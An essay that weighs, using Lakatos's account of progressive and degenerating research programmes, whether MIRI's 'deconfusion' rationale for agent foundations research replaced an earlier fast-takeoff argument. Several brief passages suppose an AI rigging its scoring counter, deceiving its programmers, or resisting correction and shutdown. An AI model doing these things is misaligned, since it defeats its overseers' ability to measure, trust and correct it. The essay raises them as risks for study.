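# Was deconfusion the original case for agent foundations or a later defence? A reading through Lakatos

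## What is agent foundations research, and what is the complaint about its justification?

Agent foundations is research on the basic theory of agents, which are systems that form beliefs about the world, choose between actions and pursue goals. It draws on mathematical logic, probability, decision theory and philosophy. Its researchers hope to make advanced AI do what its makers intend, which the field calls "aligning" the AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began this work and did most of it for years.

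Supporters have given two main reasons for agent foundations research. One is that AI may go from human-level ability to superintelligence too suddenly for anyone to correct a mistake. The other is that people understand agency too poorly to align an advanced AI, however slowly AI develops. MIRI named the second reason "deconfusion" in 2018, and a critic may suspect that it replaced the first because the first had become hard to defend. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called research programmes that depend on such repairs "degenerating", and the dispute is over whether agent foundations is one of them.

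In a strategy update of January 2024, MIRI recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities around the risk, made agent foundations a focus from 2013, shifted towards more engineering-heavy alignment work in 2017, and in 2023 put policy and public communication ahead of research. With that last change MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team, as Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. The work continues elsewhere, for instance at Dovetail, whose mission, according to *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, is to understand the nature of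 AI agents through foundational mathematics.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, 2014) set out the agenda from which the field takes its name. Most of it concerns what they call "highly reliable agent designs". One problem is how an agent should model a world that contains it, since the standard mathematics places the agent outside, exchanging signals with its surroundings. Another is what an ideal procedure for making decisions would be. A third is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to claims that logic already settles but that it has not had time to work out, such as the value of a distant digit of pi. A fourth is how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. The agent cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because then the successor would not be smarter. If both rely on the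 same formal logic, theorems that build on Gödel's work also prevent the agent from proving that its successor reasons soundly.

The agenda also covers tolerance of human error and the learning of human values. One toy problem in error tolerance is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a motive to press the button itself or to keep others from pressing it. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that mathematicians could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that bore on aligned systems in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI. For example, it would be unwise to have an AI design the safeguards against deception if it had reasons to deceive its programmers.

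### A problem that more computing would not solve

In a 2015 fundraising post, *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI described a programmer who has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories. Her one simple goal is for the universe to contain as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and she does not mind how the machine achieves this. MIRI asked what program she should write, and answered that nobody yet knew.

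Many hard problems in AI, by contrast, could be solved crudely with unlimited computing. Suppose an unbreakable box displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A programmer with unlimited computing could write a program that treats every possible computer program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works. Her program would discard the guesses that disagree with what the box has done so far and give more weight to the simpler ones that remain. It would then give whichever answers the remaining guesses predict will score highest. This would take far too long on any real machine, but she knows what she is trying to approximate and only has to find a method that needs less computing.

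Everything in that method hangs on the score. The program never looks inside its guesses; it asks each one only what number will come out. (This is also why the box has to be unbreakable. Otherwise the best-scoring plan is very likely to pop it open and rig the counter.)

The machine has no counter for diamond, so to pursue it, the machine must predict the future and estimate how much diamond the prediction contains. But its hypotheses about the world are arbitrary programs in which nothing is labelled "carbon atom". Even if the programmer solves this, the machine may then study physics and replace the atoms in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons, and later with something stranger. Its goal would still refer to atoms, which would no longer be among the basic items in its model, and it would need a way to find diamond in the new model. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem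 of ontology identification. More computing does not help, because the programmer cannot yet say what the machine should compute.

MIRI looked for such problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. It did not expect anyone to run the solutions. It took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but people who wrote practical chess programs needed the idea, and almost half a century later one of those programs, Deep Blue, beat the world champion.

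In the comments under the post, Jacob Cannell objected that assuming unlimited computing might make the problem look impossible, because researchers would then try to model the far future in full detail. Another reader suspected that the trouble over atoms arises only for a machine with a single true model of the world. A machine with limited resources would have several models and need a way to keep them consistent, which ordinary AI research might well supply. Soares, who wrote the post, replied that builders of rule-based expert systems in the 1970s could also have claimed that only a mass of special cases would ever work, before Judea Pearl and others produced a general theory of probabilistic models. Cannell answered that this theory had displaced expert systems in only a few fields at first, and that neural networks finally replaced them. So the history supports theory-first research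 less strongly than Soares suggested, though it does show that a field can lack a concept without noticing.

Cannell also asked why researchers could not test a population of a hundred childlike AIs for safety long before superintelligence, and keep the safest designs as the population grew more capable. This assumes that there will be a period when such tests are possible, and that it will last long enough for researchers to learn from them.

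### Arrival, speed and jumps

Whether it will last depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People often confuse this with when human-level AI arrives. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses "timelines" for when transformative AI might come and takeoff speed for what happens afterwards. The two can vary independently. Someone may expect human-level AI in fifty years and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI in five years followed by decades of gradual improvement.

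The textbook separately lists continuity, which is whether progress comes in jumps. Continuous progress can still be very fast. AI could improve enormously within a month while each day's gain followed the trend of the days before. Progress can also jump once and then plateau. How much warning people get depends on both speed and continuity. If progress is fast but continuous, people can extrapolate from the trend if they have time, whereas a jump may come without any trend beforehand.

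Much of the older argument about AI risk concerned a *fast local takeoff*, in which a single project reaches superintelligence within days to months and outruns everyone else. A takeoff can be fast without being local. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, but he doubts that any single project would leave the rest behind.

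These distinctions determine what a given sentence is evidence for. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that solutions to their problems would help whether smarter-than-human systems came "in ten years or in one hundred years". That remark is about when such systems would arrive. People who expected either an overnight or a slow takeoff could agree with it, so it is not evidence of which Soares and Fallenstein expected.

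### Two cases for the same research

Both cases for agent foundations begin from the claim that building a system and testing it will not be enough. MIRI liked to illustrate this with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by selection, to design an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions left out the usual component and used the circuit board's tracks as a radio, which picked up and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation of only the board's seemingly relevant features would never have revealed this possibility. A search process smarter than its designers should find many more solutions like this.

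The two cases part over why testing falls short. On the takeoff case, developers will run out of time:

1. AI will go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within days to months.
2. This will happen inside one project, and nobody outside will be strong enough to contain the result.
3. A superintelligent system whose goals differ from those its makers intended will resist correction.
4. In so short a period, developers cannot find faults in weaker systems and repair them before the system is beyond their control.
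5. Getting the design right beforehand requires a theory of reliable reasoning and agency that ordinary AI research will not supply in time.

On the deconfusion case, developers do not know what they should be testing for. The fullest statement comes from Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. By deconfusion he means becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides; the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. At twenty he could think about it clearly, and not through any greater gift than theirs. Georg Cantor and others had worked out the concepts in the meantime, and he could simply learn them. The argument built on this idea has the following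 premises:

1. Smarter-than-human AI will bring enormous powers of optimisation to bear on the world, and the greater the power, the more precisely people must aim it.
2. Present concepts of "optimisation", "aiming" and "agency" are too confused to allow that precision.
3. People can build such AI without clearing up the confusion, much as evolution produced human minds with no understanding of what it was producing.
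4. A system that people build in this way may pursue internal goals quite different from the ones they trained it towards.
5. Research aimed directly at the confusion can reduce it, and those who achieve this can pass the result on to the people who build AI.

The first list depends on speed from its opening line. The second list doesn't mention speed, although it could still rely on it as an unstated premise.

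Supporters have given other reasons too. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, by Issa Rice and David Manheim (2022), collects four. The most modest is that the research yields some useful understanding, whether or not it deserves priority. Deconfusion is another. The remaining two are stricter versions of deconfusion: that the research will produce a theory exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up, or one exact enough to predict how any agent will behave. Rice and Manheim found that supporters had sometimes used more than one of these arguments, or had left it unclear which they meant. Although they had consulted participants in the debate, they did not list the takeoff case as a separate argument. That omission would be equally natural if supporters had dropped the takeoff case by then or if it had never been their main reason for this particular research.

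### The complaint and the reply

The strongest version of the complaint is that MIRI kept the same research but changed its reason for doing it. In 2014 MIRI was working on decision theory, logical uncertainty and agents that form part of their own world. In 2018 it was still working on them, and Soares described even its new software projects as tackling "the same sort of problem that we've always been attacking". The original reason was a forecast about how AI would develop, and the new one was a claim about gaps in human understanding. The reason changed just as the forecast was losing support among people who worked on AI safety. If the forecast had really motivated the research, weaker belief in it should have changed the research, or at least made it less urgent.

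On this view, the new premise is also harder to refute. Events can show that takeoff is slow, but it is less clear what would show that people are *not* confused about agency, especially when part of Soares's evidence is that he himself would struggle to explain "optimisation" and "aiming" without talking nonsense. Lakatos used "degeneration" to describe adjustments that protect a position from contrary evidence and predict nothing new.

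The reply is that no exchange took place. Nobody could write the diamond program in 2015, and this would have been just as true in a world where AI took a century to get from human level to superintelligence. The same 2015 post maintained that researchers cannot be sure what the problem is until they understand it formally. Three years later Soares wrote that naming a problem precisely is half the battle, which is nearly the same thought. Rice and Manheim file remarks by Yudkowsky from 2016 and by Soares from 2017 under deconfusion, though neither passage uses the word. Soares himself opens the 2018 update by saying that resolving fundamental confusions had been MIRI's goal "for many years". (He is an interested witness, and the older texts should count for more than his recollection.)

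On this account, the possibility of a sudden takeoff was a reason to worry about AI and made failure more serious, but it was never the reason to work on these particular problems. Researchers therefore had no need to change course when opinion about takeoff shifted, and the term "deconfusion", introduced in 2018, was only a new name for the reason they already had.

The lateness of the name still needs explaining. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, said that without the concept of deconfusion the institute's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". A defender can say this explains the misunderstanding, because outsiders who lacked the concept could not see the real reason for the research and assumed it was the argument about takeoff that they already associated with MIRI. A critic will wonder how MIRI could have argued publicly for the research for four years without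 the one idea that makes sense of it. Much depends on what MIRI's people wrote before 2018, and on whether the reasons they gave would still hold if takeoff were going to be slow.

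## When does a research programme degenerate, according to Lakatos?

Lakatos wanted to distinguish changes to a research programme that add to knowledge from those that only protect a favoured idea. Scientists change their assumptions under pressure all the time, and he thought they were usually right to, so such changes do not by themselves make a programme degenerate.

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) gave his main account of research programmes in a long essay, "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", published in Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He was trying to repair Karl Popper's philosophy. On a simple reading of Popper, an honest scientist specifies beforehand which observation would make her give up her theory, and gives it up if she makes that observation.

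Lakatos replied with a story. A physicist before Einstein uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly found planet, and the planet strays from it. Instead of giving up Newton's laws, the physicist supposes that a second, unseen planet is pulling on the first, and asks for a bigger telescope. The telescope shows nothing, so he supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the second planet, and asks for a satellite to detect the dust. The satellite finds no dust, so he supposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Success at any stage would have been a triumph for Newton's laws, but none of the failures counts against them, and people may eventually stop mentioning the planet.

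The physicist can do this because nobody can predict what will appear in the sky tonight from Newton's laws alone. As *Imre Lakatos* (2016) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an astronomer also needs assumptions about where the bodies are, how heavy they are and how fast they move. If the laws and assumptions together imply an observation that does not occur, at least one of them must be false, but the astronomer cannot work out by logic alone which to drop.

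### Core, belt and plan

Lakatos therefore looked at series of theories that share a *hard core*, instead of asking whether a single theory was scientific. The hard core consists of the claims that the programme's adherents have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The programme also has a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number of planets or how the atmosphere bends light. The *negative heuristic* is the rule that when a prediction fails, researchers must blame the belt and leave the core alone.

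Following that rule alone would be stubbornness. A serious programme also has a *positive heuristic*, a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, at first ignoring the pull between them. He replaced the points with solid balls, which took difficult mathematics and delayed his *Principia* by more than a decade, and went on to spinning balls and planets that disturb one another. According to Lakatos, Newton began to worry about the observations only around this stage. He had made the earlier changes without being forced to by observations, because he already knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them.

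Replacing parts of the protective belt is therefore a normal part of research. Lakatos saw no fault in setting anomalies aside for years while following the programme's plan. He thought that researchers who drop an idea at its first failure never find out what it could have done. He even defended Niels Bohr for continuing to develop an atomic model whose basic assumptions contradicted one another.

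### The two tests

The tests apply to a series of theories. Researchers arrive at each new theory by adding assumptions to the previous one, or by reinterpreting its terms, in order to deal with some anomaly. Each theory must keep whatever in its predecessor still stands. Lakatos then defines progress as follows:

- The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory has more empirical content than the one before, which means that it predicts some new and unexpected fact.
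- It is *empirically progressive* if observation also confirms some of this extra content.
- It is *progressive* if it passes both tests, and *degenerating* if it does not.

Read strictly, the definition would count any bold conjecture as degenerating while its predictions were still untested. Lakatos relaxed it for whole programmes, requiring every step to add empirical content but only some of that content to be confirmed from time to time.

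A new fact must also be improbable, or even impossible, given what people already believed. Someone who sees one white swan, concludes that all swans are white, and then finds a second white one has made no progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the fact is also judged against rival programmes. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, far more precisely than Descartes's followers could, and the comet came back as he had calculated.

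Yet a researcher could pass both tests by cheating. Suppose she rescues a theory of planetary motion by adding an excuse for its latest failure, together with a surprising and unrelated claim about eels. If the claim about eels proves true, the new theory has extra content and some of it has been confirmed. Lakatos acknowledged this problem, known as the tacking paradox, and said that additions must be connected to the theory by more than the word "and".

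### Three senses of "ad hoc"

People call an explanation ad hoc when they suspect that someone made it up to get out of a difficulty. Lakatos distinguished three faults that the phrase can refer to:

1. **The new hypothesis adds no content.** It deals with the anomaly and predicts nothing else. Lakatos's example is Galileo's idea that the natural motion of earthly objects is circular, which ruled out nothing that the theories he hoped to improve on had not already ruled out.
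2. **The hypothesis adds content, but observation confirms none of it.** In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed a theory of radiation that made several new predictions, and every one failed.
3. **The hypothesis does not follow from the programme's positive heuristic.** It may predict new facts, and some of them may even be true, but it is a patch that nothing in the plan led up to. Lakatos's example is the radiation formula that Max Planck published in 1900. It was correct, but Planck first reached it by finding an expression that fitted the measurements, and only afterwards looked for the physics behind it.

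The third fault is the hardest to establish, because a critic first has to know what the programme's plan was. If its adherents never wrote one down, they can claim afterwards that almost any change was in the spirit of the plan, and a critic can deny it just as easily.

Lakatos used the distinction to criticise Marxism and much of social psychology. He thought Marxism had a unified plan but devised its auxiliary theories only after the events they explained. When workers in industrial countries grew richer instead of poorer, for example, Marxists explained it with a theory of imperialism that led to no new facts. In that part of social psychology, he thought, researchers made small statistical predictions that often came true, but no governing idea connected them.

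### Neptune and Vulcan

The first step in Lakatos's story about the stray planet really happened, twice, and the same astronomer took it both times.

By the 1840s Uranus had drifted more than a minute of arc from the place that Newtonian tables gave for it. This is about a thirtieth of the width of the full moon, and far more than astronomers could put down to faulty observation. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris supposed that an unknown planet further out was pulling on Uranus. He worked backwards from the errors to the planet's position and sent the result to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory. On 23 September 1846, the day the letter arrived, Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. (Not everything in the calculation was right. Le Verrier had put the planet about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, and the true figure is about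 30. Lakatos requires only that some of the new content be correct.)

Mercury was the other planet whose motion did not match predictions. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, shifts slowly over the centuries. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the pull of the known planets accounted for all but 38 seconds of arc per century of this shift. Simon Newcomb later revised the remainder to 43. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies between Mercury and the sun. Within months a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault reported seeing a dark spot cross the sun's face. Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. But the body Lescarbault described would have had only about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to produce the effect. Astronomers searched for Vulcan during eclipses for half a century.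 Two of them thought they had seen it in 1878, but nobody could confirm it.

In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that the trouble would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This altered the hard core, and Hall had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury. In 1915 Albert Einstein obtained the 43 seconds from general relativity without adjusting anything. Lakatos argued that only this success turned a familiar anomaly into a refutation of Newton. He put the delay at 85 years, though Einstein's calculation came 56 years after Le Verrier's announcement.

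Le Verrier reasoned in the same way about both planets. Each time he kept Newton's laws, changed the list of bodies in the solar system and told other astronomers where to look, so both hypotheses pass the first test by predicting something new. Neptune also passes the second because astronomers found it. They never found Vulcan, which makes that hypothesis ad hoc in the second of Lakatos's senses, even though Le Verrier had not avoided testing it. In 1859 nobody could have told from his argument alone that Vulcan would fail where Neptune had succeeded. If he had instead responded to each empty eclipse photograph by making Vulcan a little smaller and darker, each change would have reduced the hypothesis's empirical content. A series of such changes is what Lakatos meant by degeneration.

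### Does it matter where a hypothesis came from?

If a fact is new only when nobody yet knows it, as the first test requires, Einstein deserves no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about since 1859. This is a problem for the test, because physicists regarded his explanation as some of the best evidence for his theory.

Lakatos saw the problem in the case of Bohr, who in 1913 derived the formula for hydrogen's spectral lines that Johann Balmer had published in 1885. Lakatos answered that Bohr's fact was new because it was about differences in energy between an electron's orbits, while Balmer's was about lines in a spectrum. This is too generous, since almost any new theory redescribes old facts in its own terms and could be given the same credit.

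Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos in London, suggested a better answer in a 1973 article, "Why Did Einstein's Programme Supersede Lorentz's?" He argued that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if the hypothesis was not designed to account for it, however long people have known the fact. John Worrall, another member of the group, developed this idea, which philosophers now call *use-novelty*. In Worrall's version, a fact does not support a hypothesis if the scientist needed it to settle some detail of the hypothesis, because the hypothesis was then bound to agree with it.

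Le Verrier used the errors in the predicted position of Uranus to work out where Neptune was, so Neptune's explaining those errors added no support for Newton's theory. The support came when Galle found the planet with his telescope. Similarly, Hall chose the exponent in his law of gravity to fit Mercury's orbit, so he could not also offer that orbit as evidence for the law. Einstein had no such number to choose, so Mercury's orbit could count as evidence for his theory.

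Zahar's and Worrall's versions can give different verdicts. Einstein thought about Mercury's orbit for years. In 1913 he and Michele Besso applied an earlier version of his theory to it and got 18 seconds of arc per century, which was too small. A biographer might conclude that explaining Mercury's orbit was one of his aims, and on a strict reading of Zahar the orbit would then no longer count as a novel fact. Worrall's version avoids this, because a scientist can want to explain a fact without using it to settle a detail the theory leaves open.

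This is why the date and origin of a hypothesis matter, though not equally. Someone who proposed a hypothesis before anyone knew the fact cannot have fitted it to the fact. If she proposed it afterwards, she may or may not have fitted it, so a critic has to find out how she arrived at it.

Many philosophers have denied that a hypothesis earns extra support by predicting a fact before it is known. John Stuart Mill complained in 1843 that people wanted to give a hypothesis extra credit for such predictions, when it would explain the facts equally well if they had been known all along. John Maynard Keynes made the same objection in terms of probability in 1921: how probable a theory is on some evidence depends on the theory and the evidence, not on which came first. Suppose two astronomers write down the same hypothesis, one before an observation and one after. It seems absurd that the observation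 should support the first copy more strongly than the second. In his essay, Lakatos grants that Mill and Keynes were right if the aim is to prove theories or make them probable, but he denies that this is the aim. He wants to measure growth, which requires a starting point.

A reader who does care about probability need not follow him, because probability also gives a reason to distrust fitted hypotheses. In Bayes's rule, the weight of a piece of evidence depends on a ratio:

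probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false

If Le Verrier was right about why Uranus strayed from its predicted positions, his prediction was likely to fall within one degree of Neptune. If he was wrong, and his prediction was equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle along which the planets travel, the chance was about 1 in 180, so the ratio of the two probabilities is large. Hall proposed that gravity weakens with some power of distance close to 2. He could have found an exponent to match 20 seconds of arc per century, or 60, so his success with 43 was almost as likely if the idea was false as if it was true, which puts the ratio close to one.

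On this analysis, the evidence is weak because the idea was flexible, and Hall's use of the evidence is only a sign of that flexibility. This resolves the puzzle of the two astronomers with identical hypotheses. Anyone who can see exactly how much freedom the general idea allowed can ignore who wrote the hypothesis down first. This is sometimes possible in physics, because the equations show the adjustable quantities. It is much harder to tell how many other outcomes an idea could have accommodated when its claims are in ordinary language, and then the order of events may be the best evidence available.

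### How long may a failing programme continue?

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought the standard was empty and called it a "verbal ornament". Lakatos gives a programme time to develop and judges it with hindsight. But what looks like degeneration may be a pause before a long advance, so the standard has practical force only with a time limit. If Lakatos sets one, he faces the argument he had used against Popper, that anyone willing to wait this long could wait a little longer.

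Lakatos's own examples support Feyerabend. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, lagged for decades behind a rival that did without atoms, then overtook it in 1905 by explaining why tiny particles jiggle in water. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him, and chemists took about a century to discover that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. Under a fifty-year time limit, they would have abandoned Prout's programme before making that discovery. Lakatos therefore denied that degeneration alone is enough reason to eliminate a programme. In the 1970 essay, he says elimination requires a rival that explains everything the old programme had explained and predicts more.

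Lakatos answered Feyerabend more directly in "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions" (1971), where he separated judging a programme from advising the people who work on it. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided that she does not deny its poor record. She becomes irrational only when she deceives herself about how big a risk she is taking. Larry Laudan later drew a similar distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it. Lakatos did not think scientists were entirely free to persist with a degenerating programme, since editors could refuse their papers and foundations could refuse them money.

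The reply greatly weakens the standard, which no longer forbids anyone to do any particular piece of research. Feyerabend was pleased enough to dedicate *Against Method* (1975) to Lakatos as a "friend and fellow-anarchist". The standard still forbids researchers to pass off a failed prediction as a success, or to claim they expected something that in fact surprised them, and others can catch them by reading what they wrote at the time. It also follows that a verdict of degeneration describes a programme's record up to a certain date. It does not predict that the programme will fail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Lakatos allowed for comebacks.

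Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose conversations with Lakatos in Minneapolis in 1969 influenced the essay, wanted more practical guidance on when a theory deserves defending. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990), he proposed that researchers may defend a theory against unfavourable evidence in proportion to what it has already achieved. He compared past success to money in the bank. Only precise and unexpected predictions count for much, because a false theory would have been unlikely to get them right by luck. Meehl also required that any changes to the theory keep its core intact, develop from that core, and lead to something new.

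The rule explains why Le Verrier was right to look for Vulcan. By 1859 Newton's programme had predicted the return of Halley's comet and led to the discovery of Neptune, which justified persisting with it through several serious failures. A programme without such successes would have deserved less patience for the same manoeuvre. Meehl does not say how many excuses a given record of success permits, so Feyerabend could still ask when patience should end. But Meehl replaces the question of how long a programme has been in difficulty with the question of what it had achieved before the difficulty began, which a historian can often answer.

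Meehl's rule is hard on new programmes because they have no successes to draw on. Lakatos wanted critics to shelter such programmes from established rivals for a while. Neither Meehl nor Lakatos said how long a programme may count as new.

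## Can reasons for doing research be judged by a standard made for theories?

Lakatos wrote about series of theories and judged them by what they predict. "Agent foundations is worth working on" predicts nothing by itself. It is a recommendation about how some people should spend their time, and two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about it, because one is more willing to accept long odds or has a better alternative.

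A hypothetical laboratory asks for money in 1975 to develop fusion power, arguing that the world will run out of oil by 2000. The oil doesn't run out. The laboratory now asks for money because burning fossil fuels warms the climate, and its physicists still study the same hot gas in the same magnetic field. A critic could call this degeneration, since the forecast failed and the laboratory found another reason to continue the same work. Most people would think that unfair to fusion, but explaining why is not easy.

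### Accepting and pursuing

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, needs a different justification from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought scientists should accept whichever research tradition has solved the most important problems, but may pursue one that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it started far behind. In the early seventeenth century Galileo's physics could explain much less than Aristotle's, but on Laudan's account it was still reasonable to pursue because it was quickly explaining things that had troubled the Aristotelians.

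Researchers also pursue ideas that they know to be false. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) mention the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet that physicists study without believing it. Duerr and Fischer describe the standards for pursuing an idea as looser in some ways than those for believing it, since a good analogy may be enough to justify starting work but not belief. Rival ideas can also be worth pursuing at the same time. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, they treat the decision to pursue an idea as an investment under uncertainty. A project deserves work if what people can expect to learn from it compares well with the resources it will take. When resources are short, it must also compare well with other projects that could use them. They don't expect people to be able to put numbers on these comparisons very often.

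The distinction can apply to more than theories. Fischer points out in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that philosophers have mostly applied it to theories, then extends it to the particle colliders that physicists may build next. DiMarco and Khalifa go further in *Sins of inquiry* (2022). They treat a pursuit as a practice with its own norms for asking and answering questions, and say that researchers who break those norms are open to criticism. A critic can therefore find fault with a line of research without first finding a false theory in it.

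Lakatos's tests can apply to the factual premises behind any estimate of costs and benefits. The fusion laboratory assumed something about how long oil would last, how soon fusion would work and what the alternatives would cost, and events can support or contradict each assumption. Its rationale also included forecasts about the research itself, such as what the physicists would be able to do after ten years. Duerr and Fischer add that scientists take successful new predictions as a tentative sign of more to come. A good record by Lakatos's standard can therefore be a reason for pursuit, but it cannot be the only one, because research that has not begun has no record.

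Some projects have an unusually strong case because they will teach people something whatever the result. From the 1980s until 2012, physicists could argue that the Large Hadron Collider would be informative whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. The case for agent foundations lacks this strength because failure would be hard to interpret. If researchers fail to clear up a confusion in ten years, it may be hopeless or deeper than they thought, or they may have gone about it badly.

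### When clarifying a concept counts as progress

The deconfusion case also fits Lakatos's tests poorly because they require new facts, while the research it recommends is meant to produce better concepts. Laudan offered an answer by arguing that scientists face conceptual problems as well as empirical ones. A theory has a conceptual problem if it contradicts itself, if its central terms are vague, or if it conflicts with something else people have good reason to believe. Michael Faraday, for example, wanted an account of electricity in which bodies did not act on each other across empty space. The chemist Robert Hare pointed out that the particles in Faraday's own account still acted on their neighbours across small gaps. This was a conceptual problem, since it did not arise from a failed experiment. Laudan thought that clearing up ambiguous terms was one of the main ways science advances,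 and gave special relativity as an example.

Conceptual problems are hard to count. *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"* (1980) objects to Laudan's view that a scientific theory can have an anomaly because it conflicts with a non-scientific theory that people perceive as rational. A sceptic about deconfusion might similarly worry that anyone can declare a concept confused and later announce that it is less so.

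Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics offers a stricter check. Before he wrote about research programmes, he wrote a long dialogue in which a teacher and his pupils argue about a formula of Euler's. According to the formula, the number of corners of a solid with flat faces, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof by Cauchy that begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat, as if the solid were made of rubber. But the formula fails for some solids, such as a picture frame with mitred corners, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

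One pupil insists that such cases are not real polyhedra and tightens the definition each time to exclude them. Lakatos, in *Proofs and Refutations*, calls this monster-barring. It protects the formula from counterexamples but teaches the class nothing about solids. A better response is to ask which step of the proof fails for the picture frame. Because of the hole through its middle, the frame can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. The pupils can then restrict the theorem to solids that can be stretched flat this way, a new concept they had no reason to define before they had the proof.

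Mathematicians later replaced the 2 with 2 − 2*g*, where *g* is the number of tunnels through the solid, provided no face has a hole in it. The picture frame was then no longer an exception. The new formula also predicts −2 for a frame with two openings, and people who disliked the new concept could check that by counting. So clarifying a concept can add content in very nearly Lakatos's later sense.

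Parts of agent foundations resemble this. If someone found a concept of trust that avoided the logical obstacle to an agent relying on its successor, any logician could verify the progress. It is harder to name a counterpart to Euler's formula for "optimisation". A sharper concept of agency might also be a real advance in mathematics but no help in aligning AI, and no theorem could show that it helps. *Proofs and Refutations* supports the idea that deconfusion can be progress, but it gives no reason to think that AI safety needs this particular progress.

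### Who decides what the core is?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether Lakatos's standard condemns realism, the view that international politics is a struggle for power between states. In his *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that because no government stands above them, states tend to balance, which means that they side against the strongest power instead of joining it. Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, examined what realists did when the evidence disagreed:

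- Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979 and found that states balance against threats, which need not come from the strongest power. He called this a refinement of the theory.
- Randall Schweller argued that states more often join the stronger side in the hope of gain, and presented this as a truer form of realism than Waltz's.
- Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder explained the failure to balance in the 1930s by saying that states sometimes leave the job to one another.
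- The historian Paul Schroeder, a critic of realism, looked at Europe from 1648 to 1945 and found that most states did not respond to serious threats in the way Waltz described. Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied that hiding from a threat or joining the stronger side was also compatible with realist assumptions.

Vasquez granted that each version might be testable, but he objected that the family of versions had come to include so many contradictory predictions that one of them was bound to succeed. He compared this to a bet on the terms "Heads, I win; tails, you lose." He counted it as a sign of degeneration, along with new concepts that only explain away awkward evidence, a lack of new facts, and a lack of new claims that pass a test.

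His opponents answered that he had misidentified the programme. Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, said he had confused it with a single proposition, that balancing is common. Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, said he had put all realists into one paradigm although their assumptions differed. Waltz also rejected prediction as the right test and preferred explanation.

The argument continued three years later. Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik had brought a similar charge against realism, and *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?*, by Peter Feaver, Gunther Hellmann and colleagues, disputed it. Feaver thought the claim closest to Waltz's core was that the international system punishes states that ignore the distribution of power. He treated the claim that few states will be so foolish as only an auxiliary hypothesis. If he is right, a state's failure to balance refutes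 the core claim only if the state also goes unpunished. Hellmann doubted that realists had ever shared a fixed set of premises, and saw only rival accounts of a tradition.

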